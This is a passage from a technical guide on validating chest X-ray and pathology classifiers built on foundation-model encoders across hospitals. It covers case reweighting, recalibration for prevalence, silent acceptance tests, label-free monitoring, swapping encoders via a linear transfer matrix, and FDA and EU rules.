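A hospital can remove the link between site and disease in its existing data by weighting the cases. Each case's weight is the count expected in its cell of the site-by-label table if site and disease were unrelated, divided by the actual count. In the earlier two-hospital example, each of the 90 diseased patients from A gets a weight of 50/90 = 0.56, and each of the 10 from B gets 50/10 = 5. Cramér's V falls from 0.8 to 0, but the 100 diseased patients then provide about as much information as 36 equally weighted ones. Resampling for the same purpose closed the gap between internal and external results in the 2018 pneumonia study.

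Training on data from more hospitals also helps. Vardi and colleagues' ordinary UNI classifiers for lung cancer averaged 78.8% at other hospitals after training on one hospital and 81.6% after training on four. The four hospitals also supplied four times as many patches, so the variety of hospitals may not explain the whole difference.

The sarcoma study by Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, tested labelled slides from other laboratories. The team trained classifiers to distinguish 14 soft tissue tumours on 835 slides stained at the Royal National Orthopaedic Hospital in England. They tested them on 280 more slides from that hospital and on 813 slides, most of them stained at dozens of other hospitals. Then they added 121 slides from the second collection to the training data and repeated the tests. The accuracies below are averages over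 the 14 diagnoses before the addition:

| Encoder | Home hospital | Mostly other hospitals | Significant gain from 121 slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| TITAN | 0.93 | 0.87 | no |
| Virchow | 0.92 | 0.86 | no |
| UNI2 | 0.94 | 0.84 | yes |
| PRISM | 0.88 | 0.81 | no |
| CONCHv1.5 | 0.91 | 0.74 | yes |
| Path Foundation | 0.91 | 0.74 | yes |
| ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.47 | yes |

The encoders that had lost the most accuracy gained significantly from the extra slides. UNI2, CONCHv1.5 and Path Foundation became slightly less accurate on the home hospital's slides. The team didn't test adding 121 slides from the home hospital instead, so some of the gain may come from having more cases. The extra slides may also come from the same hospitals as the test slides.

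The 121 slides amount to about nine per diagnosis. In the liver audit, 40 labelled examinations from the new scanner were enough for a large gain. This suggests that a few dozen to about a hundred local labels can help, but neither study varied the number of labels. A hospital can find out how many it needs by plotting a learning curve on its local cases.

### An order for trying the remedies

The hospital should set one site aside from all tuning and compare every remedy with the uncorrected classifier there, looking at results for each site and calibration as well as AUROC. It makes sense to start with the remedies that cost least:

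1. Check magnification, image preparation and cropping at every site, since no later step can repair a mistake there.
2. Weight the training cases so that site and diagnosis are unrelated.
3. Try a more robust encoder, including a fine-tuned version if one exists.
4. For tissue, add stain augmentation. Keep stain normalisation only if it helps at the held-out site.
5. If the new site can supply unlabelled images and its disease prevalence is similar, try per-site standardisation and ComBat.
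6. Label 40 to 100 cases from the new site and add them to the training data. If prevalence differs or the drop is large, do this before step 5.
7. If the drop remains, train on paired scans, or try adversarial removal or adapters, which need the most data and expertise.

The version the hospital chooses this way still needs a final test at another site.

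## Setting the threshold and keeping the classifier valid

A classifier that passes its tests at other sites still outputs only a probability, and the hospital has to decide how high that probability must be before it acts. Suppose it chooses a threshold at which the TB probe has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.85, and applies it to two groups of 1,000 patients:

| | 20% have TB | 2% have TB |
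|---|---|---|
| TB patients flagged | 170 | 17 |
| TB patients missed | 30 | 3 |
| Patients without TB flagged | 120 | 147 |
| Share of flagged patients who have TB | 59% | 10% |

Whether the threshold should change for the second group depends on how the hospital chose it. If the aim was a fixed sensitivity, such as the World Health Organization's 90%, the threshold can stay the same, because a change in prevalence alone doesn't affect sensitivity, though the laboratory will do more unnecessary tests for each case it finds.

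The hospital may instead have weighed the harm of an unnecessary test against the harm of a missed case. It should then flag a patient when

p / (1 − p) > (harm of an unnecessary test) / (harm of a missed case)

where p is the patient's probability of TB. If a missed case is nine times as harmful as an unnecessary test, the right side is 1/9 and the threshold is a probability of 0.10. This only works if about one in ten patients with a predicted 0.10 really has TB, so the probabilities have to be right for the patients at hand.

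### Correcting a probability for prevalence

If only the prevalence differs, from π₁ in the training data to π₂ at the new site, the correction is simple arithmetic on the odds:

new odds = old odds × [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] / [π₁ / (1 − π₁)]

When prevalence falls from 20% to 2%, the odds multiplier is 0.0204 / 0.25 = 0.082. A predicted probability of 50% has odds of 1, so the corrected odds are 0.082 and the corrected probability is about 7.5%. A prediction of 90% becomes 42%. To flag everyone whose corrected probability is above 10%, the hospital has to raise the threshold on the uncorrected output from 0.10 to 0.58. For a logistic probe, the correction is the same as subtracting 2.5 from the constant b.

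If a probe was trained with balanced class weights, π₁ is 50% whatever the real proportion of TB patients in the training data, because the weights make both classes count equally. Where 2% of patients have TB, a prediction of 50% then becomes 2%.

The correction assumes that patients with TB look the same at the new site as in the training data, that patients without TB do too, and that the probabilities were calibrated to begin with. Prevalence seldom changes alone. A household survey has a lower TB prevalence than a chest clinic, but it also finds patients earlier, when the X-ray shows less, and its participants without TB are mostly healthy instead of ill with something else. A different machine also breaks the assumption that patients look the same at both sites. If it adds 1 to every score, the correction turns a predicted 50% at the new site into 7.5%, but the true probability is about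 3%. The tissue classifiers whose probabilities shifted between scanners would have this problem. If one site counts only culture-confirmed TB while the other accepts a doctor's diagnosis, the two prevalences measure different things.

### Recalibrating with local cases

A hospital with some labelled local patients can estimate the correction from the data instead of assuming its form. It keeps the probe as it is, treats its score as the single input to a new logistic regression without a penalty, and fits two numbers:

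new score = intercept + slope × old score

The intercept moves all the probabilities up or down, and a pure change in prevalence from 20% to 2% corresponds to an intercept of −2.5 and a slope of 1. A slope below 1 means that the old probabilities were too extreme, which is common when a probe has trained on few cases. With an intercept of −2 and a slope of 0.6, the predictions change like this:

| Old score | Old probability | New score | New probability |
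|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | −3.2 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.8 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

Recalibration keeps the patients in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change. It can't help a classifier that ranks patients badly, but it can help one like the liver audit's deep network, which ranked patients better than chance on new scanners but was useless at a threshold of 0.5.

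The number of local cases needed follows from the standard errors of the fitted intercept and slope. The table assumes a well-calibrated classifier with an AUROC of 0.85 at a site where 20% of patients have TB. Its third column is for fitting only the intercept, with the slope fixed at 1.

| Local patients | With TB | 95% margin on the odds | 95% interval for a slope of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | a factor of 1.8 either way | 0.53 to 1.47 |
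| 400 | 80 | a factor of 1.3 either way | 0.77 to 1.23 |
| 1,000 | 200 | a factor of 1.2 either way | 0.85 to 1.15 |

With 100 patients, a recalibrated probability of 10% could correspond to a true risk anywhere from 6% to 17%. That may be accurate enough to choose a threshold, and it's far better than a tenfold error in prevalence. But 100 patients give very little information about the slope, so fitting it could do more harm than good. A sensible rule is to refit only the intercept with fewer than about 100 patients and to fit the slope as well once there are several hundred. A common rule of thumb for checking calibration at a new site is to have at least 100 patients with the disease and 100 without.

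Recalibration is limited by the number of patients with TB. At 2% prevalence, a hospital needs about 1,000 patients to find 20 with the disease. It can add known TB cases from its records, which improves the estimate of the slope, but the sample then overrepresents TB and the intercept needs the prevalence correction above. Either way, the hospital should test the recalibrated classifier on patients it didn't use for recalibration.

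### A local acceptance test

Before doctors see any results, the hospital can run the classifier silently, as Memorial Sloan Kettering did with EAGLE. The hospital first locks the encoder version, image preparation, pooling, probe, recalibration and threshold.

The first weeks of a silent run mostly reveal technical faults, such as X-rays that never reach the software, a portable machine missing from the training data, or a failed crop that gives several patients the same embedding. Retrospective test sets tend to miss these problems because someone has already cleaned the images.

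The next step is to label a sample of patients, and which patients are chosen matters more than how many. Checking only the flagged patients shows how many flags are right but not how many cases the classifier misses. Suppose the probe screens 5,000 people at 2% prevalence, with sensitivity and specificity both 0.85. It flags 85 people with TB and 735 without, and leaves 4,180 unflagged, of whom 15 have TB. If the hospital tests everyone flagged and a random tenth of the rest, it does 1,238 tests instead of 5,000. But that random tenth contains only 1.5 TB cases on average, so the sensitivity estimate depends heavily on chance. Finding one case implies ten missed cases and a sensitivity of 89%, while finding three implies 30 missed cases and a sensitivity of 74%. The estimate varies less if the hospital tests a larger share of the people just below the threshold, where most missed cases probably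 lie, and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

The hospital should write down its stopping criteria before the run starts, when nobody yet has a result to defend. The limits below are examples for the 20% site:

| Check | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Images that fail or crop wrongly | More than 1% | Fix the software and restart the run |
| Share of patients flagged | Outside 22% to 36% over 200 patients | Look for a change in machines or patients |
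| Missed cases | 5 or more of the first 20 TB patients | Stop, then recalibrate or add local training cases |
| Final sensitivity | Lower 95% limit below 80% after 100 TB patients | Do not go live |

The rule on missed cases stops a classifier that misses five or more of 20 patients with the disease. A classifier with a true sensitivity of 90% has a 4% chance of being stopped. At a true sensitivity of 70%, the chance is 76%, so about a quarter of such classifiers would get through to the next check. The last rule is stricter. A classifier that catches 90 of 100 TB patients has a 95% interval from 83% to 94% and passes, while one that catches 85 fails because its lower limit is about 77%.

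### Monitoring without labels

Once the classifier is in use, labels become scarcer and less representative. Flagged patients get a sputum test and the others mostly don't, so the records contain few of the cases the classifier missed. Many hospitals therefore want a warning signal that needs no labels.

The share of patients flagged is the cheapest one. If sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, it even reveals the prevalence:

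prevalence = (share flagged − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With 16.4% flagged, the formula gives a prevalence of (0.164 − 0.15) / 0.70 = 2%, which is correct for the second group above. Now suppose a new machine lowers the specificity from 0.85 to 0.80 and the prevalence stays at 2%. The probe flags 21.3% of patients, and the formula gives a prevalence of 9%. Without labels, the hospital can't tell whether the prevalence rose or the specificity fell.

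Monitoring the embeddings has a similar weakness. A hospital can train a small classifier to separate last month's embeddings from those of the acceptance test, and an AUROC well above 0.5 means that the two sets differ. But as with site signatures, the difference may be one that the probe doesn't use.

Heat maps are a popular way to check a classifier's predictions for individual patients. Software colours the parts of the X-ray that contributed most to a prediction, and colour outside the chest is supposed to make the reader suspicious. In November 2026, *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* tested this on 303,768 decisions from each of two networks trained on NIH X-rays. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' positive predictions were wrong, depending on the network and the hospital.

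The team scored each map by its "enrichment", the share of the colour that falls inside the chest divided by the share of the image that the chest occupies. If the chest fills half the image and contains 80% of the colour, the enrichment is 1.6, and colour spread evenly gives 1. They then asked how well this number separated right positive calls from wrong ones, and compared it with the network's own confidence, measured as the distance between its score and the threshold. For the DenseNet-121, the AUROCs were:

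| Signal | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the threshold | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| Enrichment of the heat map | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |

The heat map was no better than chance at two of the three hospitals. A false alarm usually comes from something in the chest that resembles disease, so its map looks as plausible as one for a correct call. The maps also located abnormalities less precisely than radiologists did. On the Stanford images, the peak of the DenseNet's map fell inside the abnormality only 57.5% of the time, compared with 88.8% for radiologists asked to mark one point.

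Adding enrichment to a confidence-based detector never raised AUROC by more than 0.011, even at the upper end of the 95% interval, and in Hanoi it lowered the AUROC of the DenseNet's detector by 0.023. On the NIH images, calls with concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong, so the combined detector treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, calls with concentrated maps were more likely to be correct. Refitting the detector on Hanoi's labels removed the loss but gave no clear gain.

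Confidence is also a modest signal of which calls are wrong. If the Hanoi hospitals had kept only the more confident half of the DenseNet's positive calls, the share of wrong ones would have fallen from 57% to 42%. Confidence can help decide which X-rays a radiologist should reread first, but it doesn't show how many calls are wrong overall. The team advises hospitals to retune thresholds with local labels instead of checking heat maps. They tested only end-to-end networks and one way of summarising the maps, but the advice suits a linear probe well, since the distance of its score from the threshold takes almost no extra computation.

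Monitoring without labels cannot replace regularly labelling a sample of patients. The hospital can keep a running estimate of sensitivity by testing every flagged patient and a fixed number of randomly chosen unflagged patients each month. At 2% prevalence, that estimate takes many months to become precise, so the hospital should also repeat the labelled check whenever it buys a machine, changes a software version or its patient population changes.

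### Replacing the encoder

Developers release new encoders every few months, and a probe trained on one encoder's embeddings doesn't work on another's. Outside medicine, *Cross-Version Compatibility of TESSERA Embeddings Through Lightweight Translation* (2026) found that successive releases of one satellite-image encoder were incompatible until the team fitted a converter between them.

*Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 public encoders, including RAD-DINO, UNI, Virchow2 and DINOv3. The comparison used each image's ten nearest neighbours under each encoder and measured the share that each pair of encoders had in common. On 2,500 chest X-rays, the average share was 9.1%. A network with random weights shared 3.6% with the others. Agreement on other kinds of image ranged from 9.1% for mammograms to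 30.0% for tissue patches.

A nearest-neighbour classifier, or a tool that finds similar past cases, will rely on almost entirely different patients after a change of encoder. Just retraining an encoder with a new random seed can cause this. On chest X-rays, two encoders trained on disease labels and identical except for the seed shared only 6.2% to 10.0% of their neighbours, compared with 41.1% to 80.2% for the other pretraining methods. An encoder that agrees little with others can still be accurate. RAD-DINO, for example, was among the four encoders that agreed least with the rest and among the four most accurate.

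A linear probe survives the change much better, because the information it needs can be present in both embeddings in a different arrangement. The team ran a set of unlabelled X-rays through both encoders and used least squares to find the matrix M for which

old embedding ≈ M × new embedding

A new X-ray then goes through the new encoder, M turns the result into an imitation of the old embedding, and the old probe scores it. The team tried every ordered pair of the 18 encoders on 14 findings. The transferred probes kept, on average, this fraction of their original AUROC:

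| Unlabelled X-rays used to fit M | Fraction of AUROC kept |
|---|---|
| 2,048 | 0.937 |
| 4,096 | 0.987 |
| 8,192 | 1.008 |

A probe with an AUROC of 0.80 would score 0.75 after transfer with 2,048 X-rays and 0.79 with 4,096. The transfer matrix M needs thousands of images because it is large. Replacing RAD-DINO, whose embeddings have 768 numbers, with MedGemma's image encoder, whose embeddings have 1,152, requires a matrix with 884,736 entries. A transferred probe can outperform the original because the new encoder may be better. A probe for fluid around the lungs scored 0.886 on RAD-DINO and 0.894 after its transfer to MedGemma, while a new probe trained on MedGemma with up to 25,000 labels scored 0.891. When the team applied old probes directly to new embeddings of the same length, without the matrix, the mean AUROC was 0.506, about chance.

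On 50,000 bedside X-rays from Aachen's own hospital, scores fell from 0.730 to 0.705 for probes that judged whether a finding was on the left or the right, but improved slightly for probes that judged the presence and severity of findings. The team had shrunk every image to 224 pixels, so the results are weak evidence about small lesions. The X-rays used to fit M and those in the main test came from the same six datasets, so nobody has yet shown how well M works at a hospital outside them.

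These fractions measure only ranking, so a hospital that swaps its encoder should still recalibrate the probe, reset the threshold and repeat the acceptance test. If it has kept its labelled images, as it should, it can also re-extract their embeddings, train a new probe and compare it with the old probe with a matrix. With 80 labels, the old probe with a matrix may perform better if it was originally trained on more cases elsewhere.

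The team also tried a method that needs no matrix. It describes each X-ray by its similarity to 1,024 fixed reference X-rays embedded by the same encoder, which makes descriptions from different encoders comparable. This kept only 0.866 of the AUROC. It outperformed a new probe trained on 50 labels by 0.023 but did worse than one trained on 200 by 0.009. When probes trained on MIMIC-CXR in this form were applied to other datasets, their AUROC fell by 0.077 on CheXpert, 0.040 on NIH-CXR14 and 0.151 on the Vietnamese children's X-rays, but did not change significantly on PadChest or VinDr-CXR. Label quality probably contributes to these differences. A radiologist who reread some of the images agreed with 63% of the NIH labels and 86% of the VinDr-CXR labels. The drops may differ for probes on ordinary embeddings.

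A new encoder also captures information about the hospital and scanner in its own way. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained linear classifiers on embeddings of X-rays from American hospitals. The classifiers identified the scanner maker, out of 15, with an accuracy of 0.857 and the institution, out of 37, with an accuracy of 0.466. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.319 and 0.203. The similarity descriptions reduced the two accuracies to 0.631 and 0.283, still above those baselines. After changing encoders, the hospital therefore has to repeat its checks for shortcuts as well as its accuracy tests.

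### What regulators ask for

In the United States, software that helps diagnose disease from images is a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must authorise it before sale. Most such software goes through the 510(k) process, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A significant change to the product can require a new submission, which is a problem when encoders go out of date within a year.

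The FDA handles this through predetermined change control plans. It reviews the plan together with the product, and the company can then make the changes listed in the plan without a new submission for each. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025, replacing a December 2024 version), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The Aachen team suggests that such a plan could cover a change of encoder. It might specify how many unlabelled X-rays are used to fit the matrix, which locked test set the new version has to pass, and the largest acceptable drop in sensitivity.

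Companies already sell products built on foundation models, some with such a plan and some without. In January 2026 the agency cleared a program by the Israeli company Aidoc that moves urgent CT scans up the reading list when it suspects any of 11 conditions, including appendicitis and pelvic fracture. Aidoc describes a locked algorithm fine-tuned from a foundation model in the summary that the FDA (2026) released with the clearance. The FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database lists no authorised change control plan for the program.

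Qure.ai, which makes the qXR program tested in Maputo, did get a plan when the FDA cleared its chest X-ray product qXR-Detect the same month. Under the clearance letter (FDA, 2026), changes consistent with the plan need no new submission, but a departure from the plan needs one if it results in a major change in intended use or could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The plan doesn't relieve a hospital of checking each update on its own patients.

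The number of such products is uncertain because companies rarely mention foundation models in their official summaries. Innolitics' *Foundation Models in AI SaMD* (2026), a count by a consultancy that helps companies with FDA submissions, listed 14 cleared devices as of 1 May. Only two of the summaries, both Aidoc's, used the term, and the consultancy inferred eight of the 14 from press releases, research papers or what the product can do. Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026) reported that another chest X-ray program built on a foundation model was cleared in September. These clearances don't show that regulators have accepted a small probe on frozen embeddings, since Aidoc fine-tuned its model and the other companies' methods are less clear.

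The FDA has not yet finalized its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use. It published a draft in January 2025, and the final version is among its top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

The rules for a hospital that builds a probe for its own patients are less settled than those for a company that sells one. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has argued that Congress should write separate rules for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves, though this is still only a proposal. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, Gottlieb thinks these models should be regulated, but not through the process for commercial devices, and three experts the outlet interviewed agreed.

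In the European Union, the AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, on top of existing medical device law. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI has postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers, including medical devices. Until then, the existing medical device rules still apply to diagnostic software.
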